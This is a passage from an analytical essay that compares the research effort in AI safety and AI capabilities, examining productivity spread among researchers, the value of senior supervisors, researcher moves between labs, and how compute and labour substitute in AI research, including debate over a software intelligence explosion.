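In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) followed the careers of 2,887 physicists and measured each paper's impact by its citations over the next ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they wrote. It tended to come in the years when they published most, because those years held more papers.

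Even if timing is random, the physicists differed from one another. Their careers fit well with a model in which a paper's impact is the author's ability multiplied by a random draw, or luck. Ability, which Sinatra and colleagues call Q, hardly changed over a career, and luck came from the same distribution for everyone. Luck varied far more from paper to paper than Q did from physicist to physicist.

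Citations are an imperfect measure of ability. A researcher at a famous university may collect more of them for the same work, and Q would include that advantage as long as it lasted. Still, the study gives good reason to think that researchers differ persistently and that a short record exaggerates the differences.

The exaggeration can be large. Suppose s is 1.5 for output over five years, and the logarithms of people's output in consecutive five-year periods have a correlation of 0.5, so that half of the variance is lasting and half is luck. The top 1 percent in the first period would produce 20 percent of the output in that period, but only about 6 percent in the next. Even the 1 percent of people with the most lasting ability would produce only about 10 percent, because the spread of lasting ability is 1.5 × √0.5, or about 1.06.

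Good and bad luck even out over time, while differences in ability persist. A 40-person team with s = 1.5 has a chance error of 46 percent over one period. If half the variance is luck, about 23 percent would remain after many periods. A headcount therefore predicts a small team's work better over a decade than over a year, provided the team keeps its members.

### If the tail really is a power law

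Everything above assumes that the variance of output is finite, which may not be true under a strict power law. If the share of researchers producing more than x falls as x^(−α), the variance is finite when α is greater than 2, and the usual formula works once there are enough researchers. When α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. Under Lotka's inverse-square law, α is 1 and even the average is infinite.

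Under a power law with α = 1.5, the top 1 percent produce about 22 percent of output, almost the same as in a lognormal with s = 1.5, so a table of shares would hardly distinguish the two. But the typical error in a team's average shrinks more slowly under the power law, with the cube root of team size instead of the square root. Going from 40 people to 600 divides the error by only 2.5, compared with 3.9 under the lognormal. In a field of 5,000, the most productive researcher would account for roughly 5 percent of total output under the power law and 2 percent under the lognormal. As α approaches 1, the error barely shrinks with size, and a count of thousands could be nearly as unreliable as a count of dozens.

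The evidence on papers leans against this case, since careers are finite and the tails seem to thin out. It is weaker evidence about the value of discoveries, because the length of a career doesn't limit the value of a training method that can spread to every laboratory in the world. If AI progress depends mostly on a few such discoveries, the reassuring figures for large fields are too optimistic.

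### Evidence from AI research

Direct evidence on how unequal AI researchers are comes mostly from small groups of people's guesses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needs an estimate of this inequality because it models how quickly AI systems might take over AI research. Much of its model depends on research taste, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as skill in setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

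For an earlier forecast, *Takeoff Forecast*, two of the Project's members, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best researcher rather than the median one. The middle answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 times came from choosing experiments better. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 beforehand. They also cite conversations with researchers and differences in salary.

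The Project's later model assumes that research taste is lognormal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median on a log scale, so s is only about 0.42. The top 1 percent would then supply about 3 percent of total taste, and a random team of 40 would have a chance error of 7 percent. For the answer of 6.25, the same arithmetic gives an s of about 0.6 if "the best" means one person in a thousand, and about 0.8 if it means one in a hundred.

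These values are well below the spread in publications, but the two needn't conflict. Taste is one of several skills that multiply together, so finished research should vary more than taste does. The leading companies also hire selectively, which excludes many of the people who would be at the bottom of a general distribution.

The Project also surveyed 12 people on whether the lognormal shape is right. In a lognormal, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, at the top of the range as in the middle. The answers roughly fit this pattern. The gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top was 1.01 times the gain from the median to the top if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 times if they had 100 in mind. The Project rightly treats the result with great caution, because a dozen people's impressions can't establish the shape of a tail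 that contains hardly anyone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Another weakness is that the model averages the taste of a company's researchers, so a person with 3.7 times the median taste counts as much as 3.7 median researchers. But a research director's choices may decide what a hundred others work on. *Takeoff Forecast* seems to allow for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an actual company, with its mix of researchers, is already 2.5 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. Averaging a lognormal with s = 0.6 would make it only 1.2 times as fast. Either the spread is much wider than the survey suggests, or the best researchers make their colleagues more productive.

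In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested how well researchers choose experiments, rather than relying on opinion. They recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI laboratories, for eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The experts described their experiments to the same AI coding agent instead of writing code themselves, and the agent ran the experiments on one chip with a limit of 40 hours of computing time. This setup was meant to make differences in results reflect choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

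The test could in principle measure s, but Jaffe and Sherburn designed it to set a human standard for judging AI models, so they took the best expert on each task as the baseline. They report a large variance in human performance but give no figure for it. With an average of three experts per task and one attempt each, it would be hard to tell a skilled researcher from a lucky one.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results for AI models show how much the unit matters. They scored each model by how little computing time it needed to match a given result, and by how good its final result was. Between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, the first score rose about 85-fold and the second about fivefold. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the best expert's computing time, but its final score was only 14 percent higher. Two human researchers could likewise look very unequal on one scale and nearly equal on the other. A claim that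 top researchers have 3.7 times the taste of ordinary ones therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

The tasks also favour steady improvement over rare discoveries. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify every final solution the experts submitted. It classed 20 percent as following existing recipes, 72 percent as combining known parts and 8 percent as changing one of the parts. None contained a component new to the literature. If a few inventive researchers account for most of a field's progress, an experiment like this would miss what distinguishes them.

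None of this evidence gives a separate spread for safety research. Anthropic has tested whether researchers agree on which of two safety research proposals is better. A second researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the 92 pairs, and those scores matched the stated preference 83 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent, so the judgement isn't arbitrary. But the comparison only ranks proposals, and s depends on how much better the good ones are.

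## Seniority and where the strongest researchers work

Luck in who joins which team evens out as a field grows. But if stronger researchers tend to choose capabilities over safety, each new group of recruits has the same bias as the last, so the gap between the average researcher in each field stays the same however many people join.

The lognormal model shows how large the gap could be. Suppose log output has the same standard deviation, s, in both fields, but the typical researcher in one field is d standard deviations higher. That field's average output per person is then higher by a factor of e^(d × s), regardless of how many researchers either field has.

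| Gap between typical researchers (d) | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 |

A gap of half a standard deviation is modest, putting the typical member of the stronger field at the 69th percentile of the weaker one. With s = 1, it would turn the earlier headcount ratio of 8.3 to 1 into an output ratio of about 14 to 1 if capabilities had the stronger people, or about 5 to 1 if safety did. Luck alone typically changed the output ratio far less, even with s = 1.5.

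The formula treats each researcher as a separate producer. That fits an exceptional researcher who works alone, but much of a senior researcher's contribution shows up in other people's work.

### What a senior researcher adds to a team

In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees put great weight on research taste, which MATS calls perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, the host explains how MATS sorts researchers into "Connectors", who define new research agendas, "Iterators", who develop them through experiments, and "Amplifiers", who help teams grow. Headcounts weight all three equally, but if a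 Connector picks a fruitless question, twenty Iterators can work on it for a year and produce little of value.

Senior researchers also supervise, and inside a company they have to persuade others to give a project chips, permission to publish and engineers willing to build the result into a product. MATS's interviewees said that safety work on commercial models has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The laboratories mostly give this work to their own engineers. A newcomer with a good method probably needs someone established to get it adopted.

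An invented example shows how much supervision alone could matter. Two teams have 20 people each. A senior researcher who supervises no one produces 3 units a year. A junior produces 1 unit with a supervisor and 0.4 without one. Supervising each junior takes a tenth of a senior's time, and a senior can supervise at most four.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 4 | 1 |
| Juniors with a supervisor | 16 | 4 |
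| Juniors without a supervisor | 0 | 15 |
| Output of seniors' own work | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Output of juniors' work | 16 | 10 |
| Total output | 23.2 | 11.8 |

Team A produces almost twice as much with the same headcount, and two fields of 2,000 people with the same proportions as these teams would differ by the same factor. Counting each senior as three juniors would miss most of this difference, because it would put the teams at the equivalent of 28 and 22 juniors, a gap of 27 percent.

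In this example, one more junior adds 0.4 units to Team B and one more senior adds 4.2, of which 2.4 come from juniors who now have a supervisor. An organisation in Team B's position would do better to turn away ten promising juniors if that got it one senior. This result depends heavily on the 0.4 figure for unsupervised juniors. If they did as well as supervised ones, the 27 percent gap would be about right.

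### When a star dies

Senior researchers' effect on their collaborators is hard to measure, because strong researchers choose strong collaborators. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoids this problem by studying sudden deaths, which end collaborations for reasons unrelated to how the collaborators' work was going. The study identified 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, using criteria such as citations, grants, patents and early-career prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active in research.

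The 112 stars who died had 5,267 coauthors on American medical school faculties. Azoulay and colleagues paired 96 percent of these coauthors with a similar coauthor of a living star, matched on career age, publication record and history of collaboration. They compared the two groups' publications before and after the deaths, weighting each paper by how often other researchers cite the journal it appeared in.

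After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent, or about 5 percent excluding papers written with the star. The fall became statistically clear after three to four years, and output didn't recover. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so their combined loss equals the whole output of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own work, whereas a headcount would fall by only one.

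Interrupted projects can't be the main reason coauthors' output fell after a star's death, because the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier, and close or recent collaborators didn't lose significantly more than others. Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether stars had mattered as gatekeepers. Coauthors of stars with ties to the panels that award federal grants didn't lose significantly more, and neither did coauthors of the stars who were most central in the network of elite scientists. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics did have an additional fall in output of more than a tenth, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas.

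The tests are weaker evidence against gatekeeping than they are for ideas. The estimate for central stars is too imprecise to rule out an extra loss of about a tenth, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test influence over journal editors. Gatekeeping could matter more in an AI company, where a few managers allocate the chips, than in a medical school.

The estimate also shrank as the work progressed. Azoulay and colleagues put the fall at 8 to 18 percent in a 2007 draft with 137 stars, 5 to 10 percent in a December 2008 draft with 161 stars, and 5 to 8 percent in the final version.

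These results are only a loose guide to AI. The study covers faculty but not students or postdoctoral researchers, so it doesn't measure supervision of beginners. Azoulay and colleagues warn that fields that rely more on capital equipment may behave differently, and AI research relies heavily on compute. They also note that when one group of researchers shrinks, another may grow to replace it. The fall among coauthors may therefore overstate the loss to science as a whole.

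Patents offer a setting closer to industrial research. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked American tax and patent records and found that eight years after an inventor's premature death, co-inventors earned 4 percent less and had 15 percent fewer citation-weighted patents. A 2015 draft by Jaravel and colleagues used 4,714 such deaths. The study covered inventors in general. It attributes the loss to the experience that close-knit teams build up by working together, and rules out help from stronger inventors to weaker ones as the main explanation.

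Part of the apparent benefit of seniority may come from familiarity with particular colleagues. A company that hires a famous researcher gets her judgement but not her old team's shared habits, unless the team comes too. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, while inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. Similarly, if a laboratory closes a safety team, its members could all find other safety jobs, leaving the headcount unchanged, and still produce less for years.

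### Too few people to supervise

MATS's interviewees said that even organisations with money to hire were short of people who could supervise, so they hired only people who needed little guidance and relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues. MATS presents these as impressions from interviews, and it has a stake in the subject because it trains newcomers. But hiring managers would have little reason to invent a shortage that makes their own work harder.

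Supervision doesn't seem to take many hours. In the MATS *Summer 2026* stream at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours isn't uncommon. That is about 3 to 8 percent of a forty-hour week. A permanent employee presumably needs more, but this suggests that supervision is limited more by the number of people whose guidance is worth having than by how much time they have.

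Some of the work can also go to research managers, whom a count of researchers omits. MATS reported that the median mentor in its winter 2023–24 programme said they had accomplished 10 percent more because of its research managers, who support fellows and mentors.

*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) reports that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while "deployed research talent" was growing 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications per working researcher would triple in three years.

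Kidd doesn't show how he got either number. He describes the post as mostly "hot takes" and acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he founded and runs organisations of the kind he wants people to value more. The 1.8 probably comes from MATS's own application records, while the 1.25 must rest on an estimate of the whole field. The 1.25 agrees well with the 21 to 26 percent annual growth in McAleese's counts, but this is weak confirmation, because McAleese thanks Kidd in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* for sharing data on safety organisations.

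Even if both rates are right, they don't prove that supervision is the bottleneck. Applications measure interest, and one person can apply several times. Kidd also says applications to be a mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications to be a fellow, though another version of his post has 1.5-fold. In a comment there he says MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Many people offer to supervise, and MATS turns most of them down. Some may not be good enough, and the programme may lack places for others who are. MATS's interviews also found a few large organisations that had room to supervise more people but couldn't because of internal limits on staff numbers.

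MATS also became much more selective, accepting 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, but people close to the programme disagree about whether the quality of fellows rose. One commenter on Kidd's post insisted that the median fellow had clearly got worse, and that by the end of the programme half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected this, saying that mentors' ratings and coding-test scores had consistently improved. Another commenter, who had taken part in two cohorts, thought quality had slipped slightly. Fewer people impressed him in the later cohort, but he also remembered more "very incompetent people" in the earlier one.

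They mean different things by quality. A fellow may be an excellent programmer but have little idea which safety problems matter, so someone who values strategic judgement will see a decline where Kidd sees progress. Nobody has compared safety with capabilities in even this much detail, so it is unclear which field attracts stronger researchers.

### A guess at output by career stage

One way to allow for seniority is to weight researchers by career stage. In 2026, an American university student considering a career in safety research estimated a new researcher's output at 0.30 of the field's average in the first two years, 0.70 in years three and four, and 0.80 after that. Only the first figure draws on any measurement, and that measurement isn't about career stage.

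The student's figure of 0.30 for juniors is derived from Kyvik (1989), *Productivity differences, fields of learning, and Lotka's law*, which covers publications at Norwegian universities. As the student quotes it, the more productive half of the tenured faculty wrote almost 85 percent of the output, so the less productive half wrote about 15 percent, or 0.30 of the average per person. The student then assumed that juniors belong to the less productive half. But Kyvik's figure is for tenured faculty, so it describes differences among professors and has no bearing on someone in their first year.

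The 0.70 is the student's estimate of the boundary between the two halves, and it is roughly plausible as a median. If output were lognormal, a bottom half with 15 percent of the total would imply s of about 1.04 and a median at 0.58 of the average. But the Norwegian data don't show that a third-year researcher is at the median. The student doesn't explain how the 0.80 was derived. The student relied heavily on an AI system for calculations and sources, and after a reader found two errors elsewhere in the work, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

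The scale also leaves out senior people, whom the student had no need to include. Its weights are fractions of the field's average output, and the highest is 0.80, so senior people must produce more than the average to make up the difference.

Applying the weights changes the headcount ratio only a little. Suppose 40 percent of safety researchers are in their first two years, 20 percent are in years three and four, and 40 percent are more experienced, while the shares in capabilities are 15, 15 and 70 percent. The average weight is then 0.58 in safety and 0.71 in capabilities, which corrects the ratio by only 22 percent. In the two-team example, weights of one and three likewise captured a gap of only 27 percent, when the full difference was almost twofold. Such weights leave out what senior researchers contribute to other people's work.

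AI agents may make that omission more serious. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors, because they notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Most interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. If so, the field with more senior people will also gain more from each agent.

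### Who has moved, and in which direction

The companies can use pay to attract the strongest people. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. The company reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity worth $20 million or more to keep staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

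Nolan also published figures on hiring and retention from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The ratios were published without absolute numbers, so they could describe dozens of moves or hundreds. The figures also date from June 2025. If OpenAI carries out its plan to almost double its staff in 2026, at least 44 percent of its employees at the end of the year will have joined during 2026, whatever its retention rate.

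When people move between laboratories, the ratio of safety to capabilities work changes only if they change the kind of work they do. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic because she trusts its attitude to safety may work on making Claude better at coding, in which case counting her as a gain for safety would be a mistake.

Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He left in 2024, criticising the company for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic. His move took a research leader from one company to the other without changing the field's headcount. If the evidence from biology and patents applies to AI research, his departure may have set back his former colleagues more than the loss of one researcher would suggest.

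Other senior people have moved towards safety in a looser sense. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they feared that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without adequate safeguards. Anthropic is now one of the strongest AI developers in the world, and most of its research compute doesn't go to safety. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build superintelligence. All of these moves were meant to advance safety, but at least some have added to capabilities.

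People have moved the other way too. In one anecdote, a commenter on Kidd's post who helped run recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020 said their clearest effect on any participant was that the person quit an unrelated job to do capabilities work at OpenAI. MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which leaves up to a fifth doing something else. The programme's data on where they go are limited. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, its 2025 survey had 123 respondents, who were disproportionately its engaged and successful alumni.

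Whole groups sometimes move together. By early 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had built a team of 60 for her start-up, 20 of them from OpenAI. The patent evidence suggests that colleagues who leave together keep more of their productivity than colleagues who scatter, so OpenAI may have lost more, and the start-up gained more, than they would have from 20 separate moves. DeepMind has reportedly held some departing researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they receive their normal salaries but have no active work, so a payroll count includes people who are doing no research.

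Within safety, strong researchers may already be concentrated at the big companies. Another commenter on Kidd's post claimed, without giving figures, that most AI safety work, weighted by quality, takes place there. Even on Glass.ai's broad count, the companies employ only about 41 percent of safety researchers. But the claim would still be true if their average safety researcher were about 1.4 times as productive as one elsewhere, a gap that could easily arise if stronger researchers were somewhat more likely to join them.

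## How compute and researchers depend on each other

Researchers at the big AI companies have far more chips than most researchers elsewhere, and headcounts don't measure this difference. How much it matters depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. A researcher with few chips can plan her experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models, but she eventually needs compute to test whether an idea works.

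Whitfill and Wu give F, the part of the research equation that combines compute (K) and labour (L), a form that economists use widely, with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ, the elasticity, is below 1, the inputs are complements, and no number of researchers can fully make up for missing chips. As σ approaches 0, the scarcer input alone determines effort, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

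### Small differences and large ones

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights (γ = 0.5), and choose units so that a company starts with one unit of each and an effort of 1. If the company hires more researchers without buying more compute, its effort rises to:

| Staff, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 8 times as many | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
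| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5 both inner exponents are −1, so doubling the staff raises effort to 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or 1.33. Raising staff a hundredfold gives 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. The compute term stays at 0.5 however many people the company hires, so effort never passes 2.

Doubling the staff gives nearly the same result in every column. With equal weights, the first 1 percent of extra staff adds about 0.5 percent to effort whatever σ is, and σ determines how quickly that gain shrinks as the number of researchers grows relative to the number of chips. Adding 20 percent to staff raises effort by 9 to 10 percent at all three values of σ. So σ matters little for small comparisons, but a 20 percent rise in staff still does not mean a 20 percent rise in effort.

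The weights matter more than σ at this scale. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, the percentage gain from 1 percent more of an input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on labour and σ = 1, doubling the staff multiplies effort by 1.26, compared with 1.41 when labour's weight is one half. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a similar rule from a model that breaks research into complementary tasks. In that model, a slight improvement in research machines, including AI, speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of the research budget.

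The larger the difference in staff, the more the difference in effort depends on σ. A hundred times the staff could mean twice the effort or 35 times. Most of the ratios people quote for safety and capabilities are smaller than that, but even at eight to one, the estimate of relative effort varies by a factor of two.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research drops from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute. By the formula, research effort then falls by 70 percent under fixed quotas, 53 percent at σ = 0.5, 45 percent at σ = 1 and 39 percent at σ = 2.58. The cut would slow research considerably in every case, so the case for such a policy depends less on σ than one might think from the debate about it.

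### One dataset, two answers

The direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and see how much progress each makes. That would be expensive, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from company spending. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its budget buys more compute per researcher. The increase is large if compute replaces labour easily and very small if it doesn't. In their model, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of labour raises compute per researcher by σ percent, so σ is the slope of a line through the data.

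The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the years listed for the four companies add up to only 25. With compute entered directly, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 with simulated errors in the underlying data.

Whitfill and Wu worried that this version ignores the growing size of AI models. An idea for improving the largest models may need to be tested at close to their size, and such tests take more compute as the models grow. So they reran the analysis with a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they measured by dividing its research compute by its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but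 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

The same spending can imply a σ of 2 or 0, depending on whether research compute is measured by its total amount or by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Suppose a company has 100 researchers on a constant wage and spends as much on research compute as on pay. Over several years the price of compute halves, and the company doubles its spending on compute without changing its staff. It now has four times the compute per researcher after a twofold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. But suppose its largest training runs also use four times as much compute as before. Its research compute then buys the same number of near-frontier experiments, and each costs twice as much. The number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed even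 though their price has doubled relative to wages, so σ is 0.

Real companies behaved roughly like this. Compute became much cheaper, but training runs grew faster than its price fell, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If we treat compute as the input, they bought more of something that had become cheaper, as expected with substitutes. If we treat experiments as the input, they couldn't do without something that had become more expensive, so they spent more on it.

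Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They point out that if the compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet the result went from strong substitutes to perfect complements. The compute version has better data, but a σ of 2.58 implies, with equal weights, that a company with no research chips would keep 32 percent of its research effort, which is hard to believe of a field that learns mostly by experiment. The estimate may describe modest shifts between chips and people, but it can't be right at the extremes.

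They also reran both versions with different subsets of the data and reported similar results each time. That is fair for the experiments version, whose estimates ranged from −0.77 to 0.13. The compute version was less stable, with estimates of 1.49 using only the years from 2020 and 0.89 using a different calculation of compute prices. An estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes, and 0.89 implies that a hundredfold rise in staff would multiply effort by about 7 instead of 35.

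### A ratio from one company in one year

Every series in the dataset involves guesswork. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data company, and mix researchers with operations staff. This wouldn't matter if the mix stayed constant, but the job postings discussed earlier suggest that sales staff have become a much larger part of new hiring in a single year. Pay figures come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu relied on sources such as job advertisements and salary websites, and assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay.

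The data on research compute are the weakest of the series. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to all four companies in all years. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute that year, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. By that estimate, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu assume 33 cents.

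The two figures could both be right if the 1:3 ratio counts as training many of the experimental runs that prepare for a model's final run. Epoch AI's estimate excluded those runs and counted only the run that produced each model's released version as final training. Even a wrong ratio would not matter by itself, because multiplying every value by the same constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

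If the ratio changed over time, the slope would be wrong too. Research and training compute are unlikely to have stayed in the same proportion over a decade in which training runs grew enormously. This problem affects the experiments version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the analysis contains no information about how that number changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

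### How tight is the limit?

Most of the debate about σ concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new chips. If compute and labour are complements, such an explosion would stall. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that they probably are, because complements are common elsewhere in the economy, and cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights on compute and labour, that value would cap research at about five times its present speed, however many researchers joined.

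Tom Davidson argues against so tight a limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI. He reports that estimates for the wider economy put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which implies caps between 2 and 100. He thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research because they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The table above supports his argument. At a doubling, σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.58 predict efforts of 1.33 and 1.47, so a small error in the data could hide the difference between strong complements and strong substitutes.

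He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers with little compute and plenty of labour could likewise learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, stop failing experiments early or improve models by methods that need few experiments, and only one of these has to work. As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed stock of chips can also run more experiments at a given level of capability.

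A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency gains don't make more of these possible because companies use the gains to build bigger models. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, since training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, under which having fewer experiments should have slowed progress. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.5, because the companies' staff grew quickly over the same years and could have made up for part of the loss.

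Davidson also finds the low caps implausible in themselves, because he finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress even tenfold. He therefore puts σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a cap of at least 30. His intuition concerns a situation nobody has seen, although conversations with AI researchers informed it. He also expects a shortage of compute to hold back smarter researchers less than it holds back extra ones, and cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey in support. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

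Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so that research labour rose 900-fold while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most of the five said the main constraint would be the time that experiments take to run, which depends on compute, and one said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

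If progress is proportional to effort and the weights are equal, a 900-fold rise in labour speeds up progress twofold at σ = 0.5, twentyfold at σ = 0.93 and thirtyfold at σ = 1. So the guesses fit mild complements as well as strong ones. They might also fit substitutes, if the extra workers got in one another's way. One researcher suggested that the copies might create more work for each other because they would have to review each other's code. The interviews don't establish whether a shortage of chips or this kind of crowding limits the speed-up.

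The five disagreed widely about how much more a company could get from the same chips. Their guesses at the speed-up from better allocating staff and chips ranged from 5 percent for a whole project to somewhere between tenfold and a hundredfold. One thought running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed them up by 5 percent, and another thought it would speed them up tenfold. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and don't claim the group represents the field.

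Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If the best ideas work only in very large models, researchers can't find or use them without very large amounts of compute. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found methods suited to large models because they had the chips to train them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for methods that suit small models.

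Cunningham and colleagues put compute limits first in their list of evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. They also make a rough calibration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For AI progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. They estimate 9 percent by spreading a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers over a 16-point rise in the index. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Even if it were right, it would apply only to labour. With fixed compute, equal weights on labour and compute, and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, four times the labour only doubles research effort, which would lower the estimate to about 4 percent per point.

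In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't see overwhelming evidence for a bottleneck in data, compute or experiments, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Weak evidence for a bottleneck isn't evidence that there is none, but this uncertainty means that anyone comparing two fields with very different staffing has to consider a wide range of values for σ.

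Better data may be hard to get. As an easier alternative to an experiment, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers could reveal the weights on the two inputs but would probably reveal little about σ, because managers would have to know whether doubling the staff would bring a third more progress or nearly half more. They also suggest an experiment with AI labour in place of people, which looks more promising. A company could give some teams a hundred times as many agents as others, and at that scale the predictions for different values of σ differ widely.

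### When the chips do the labour

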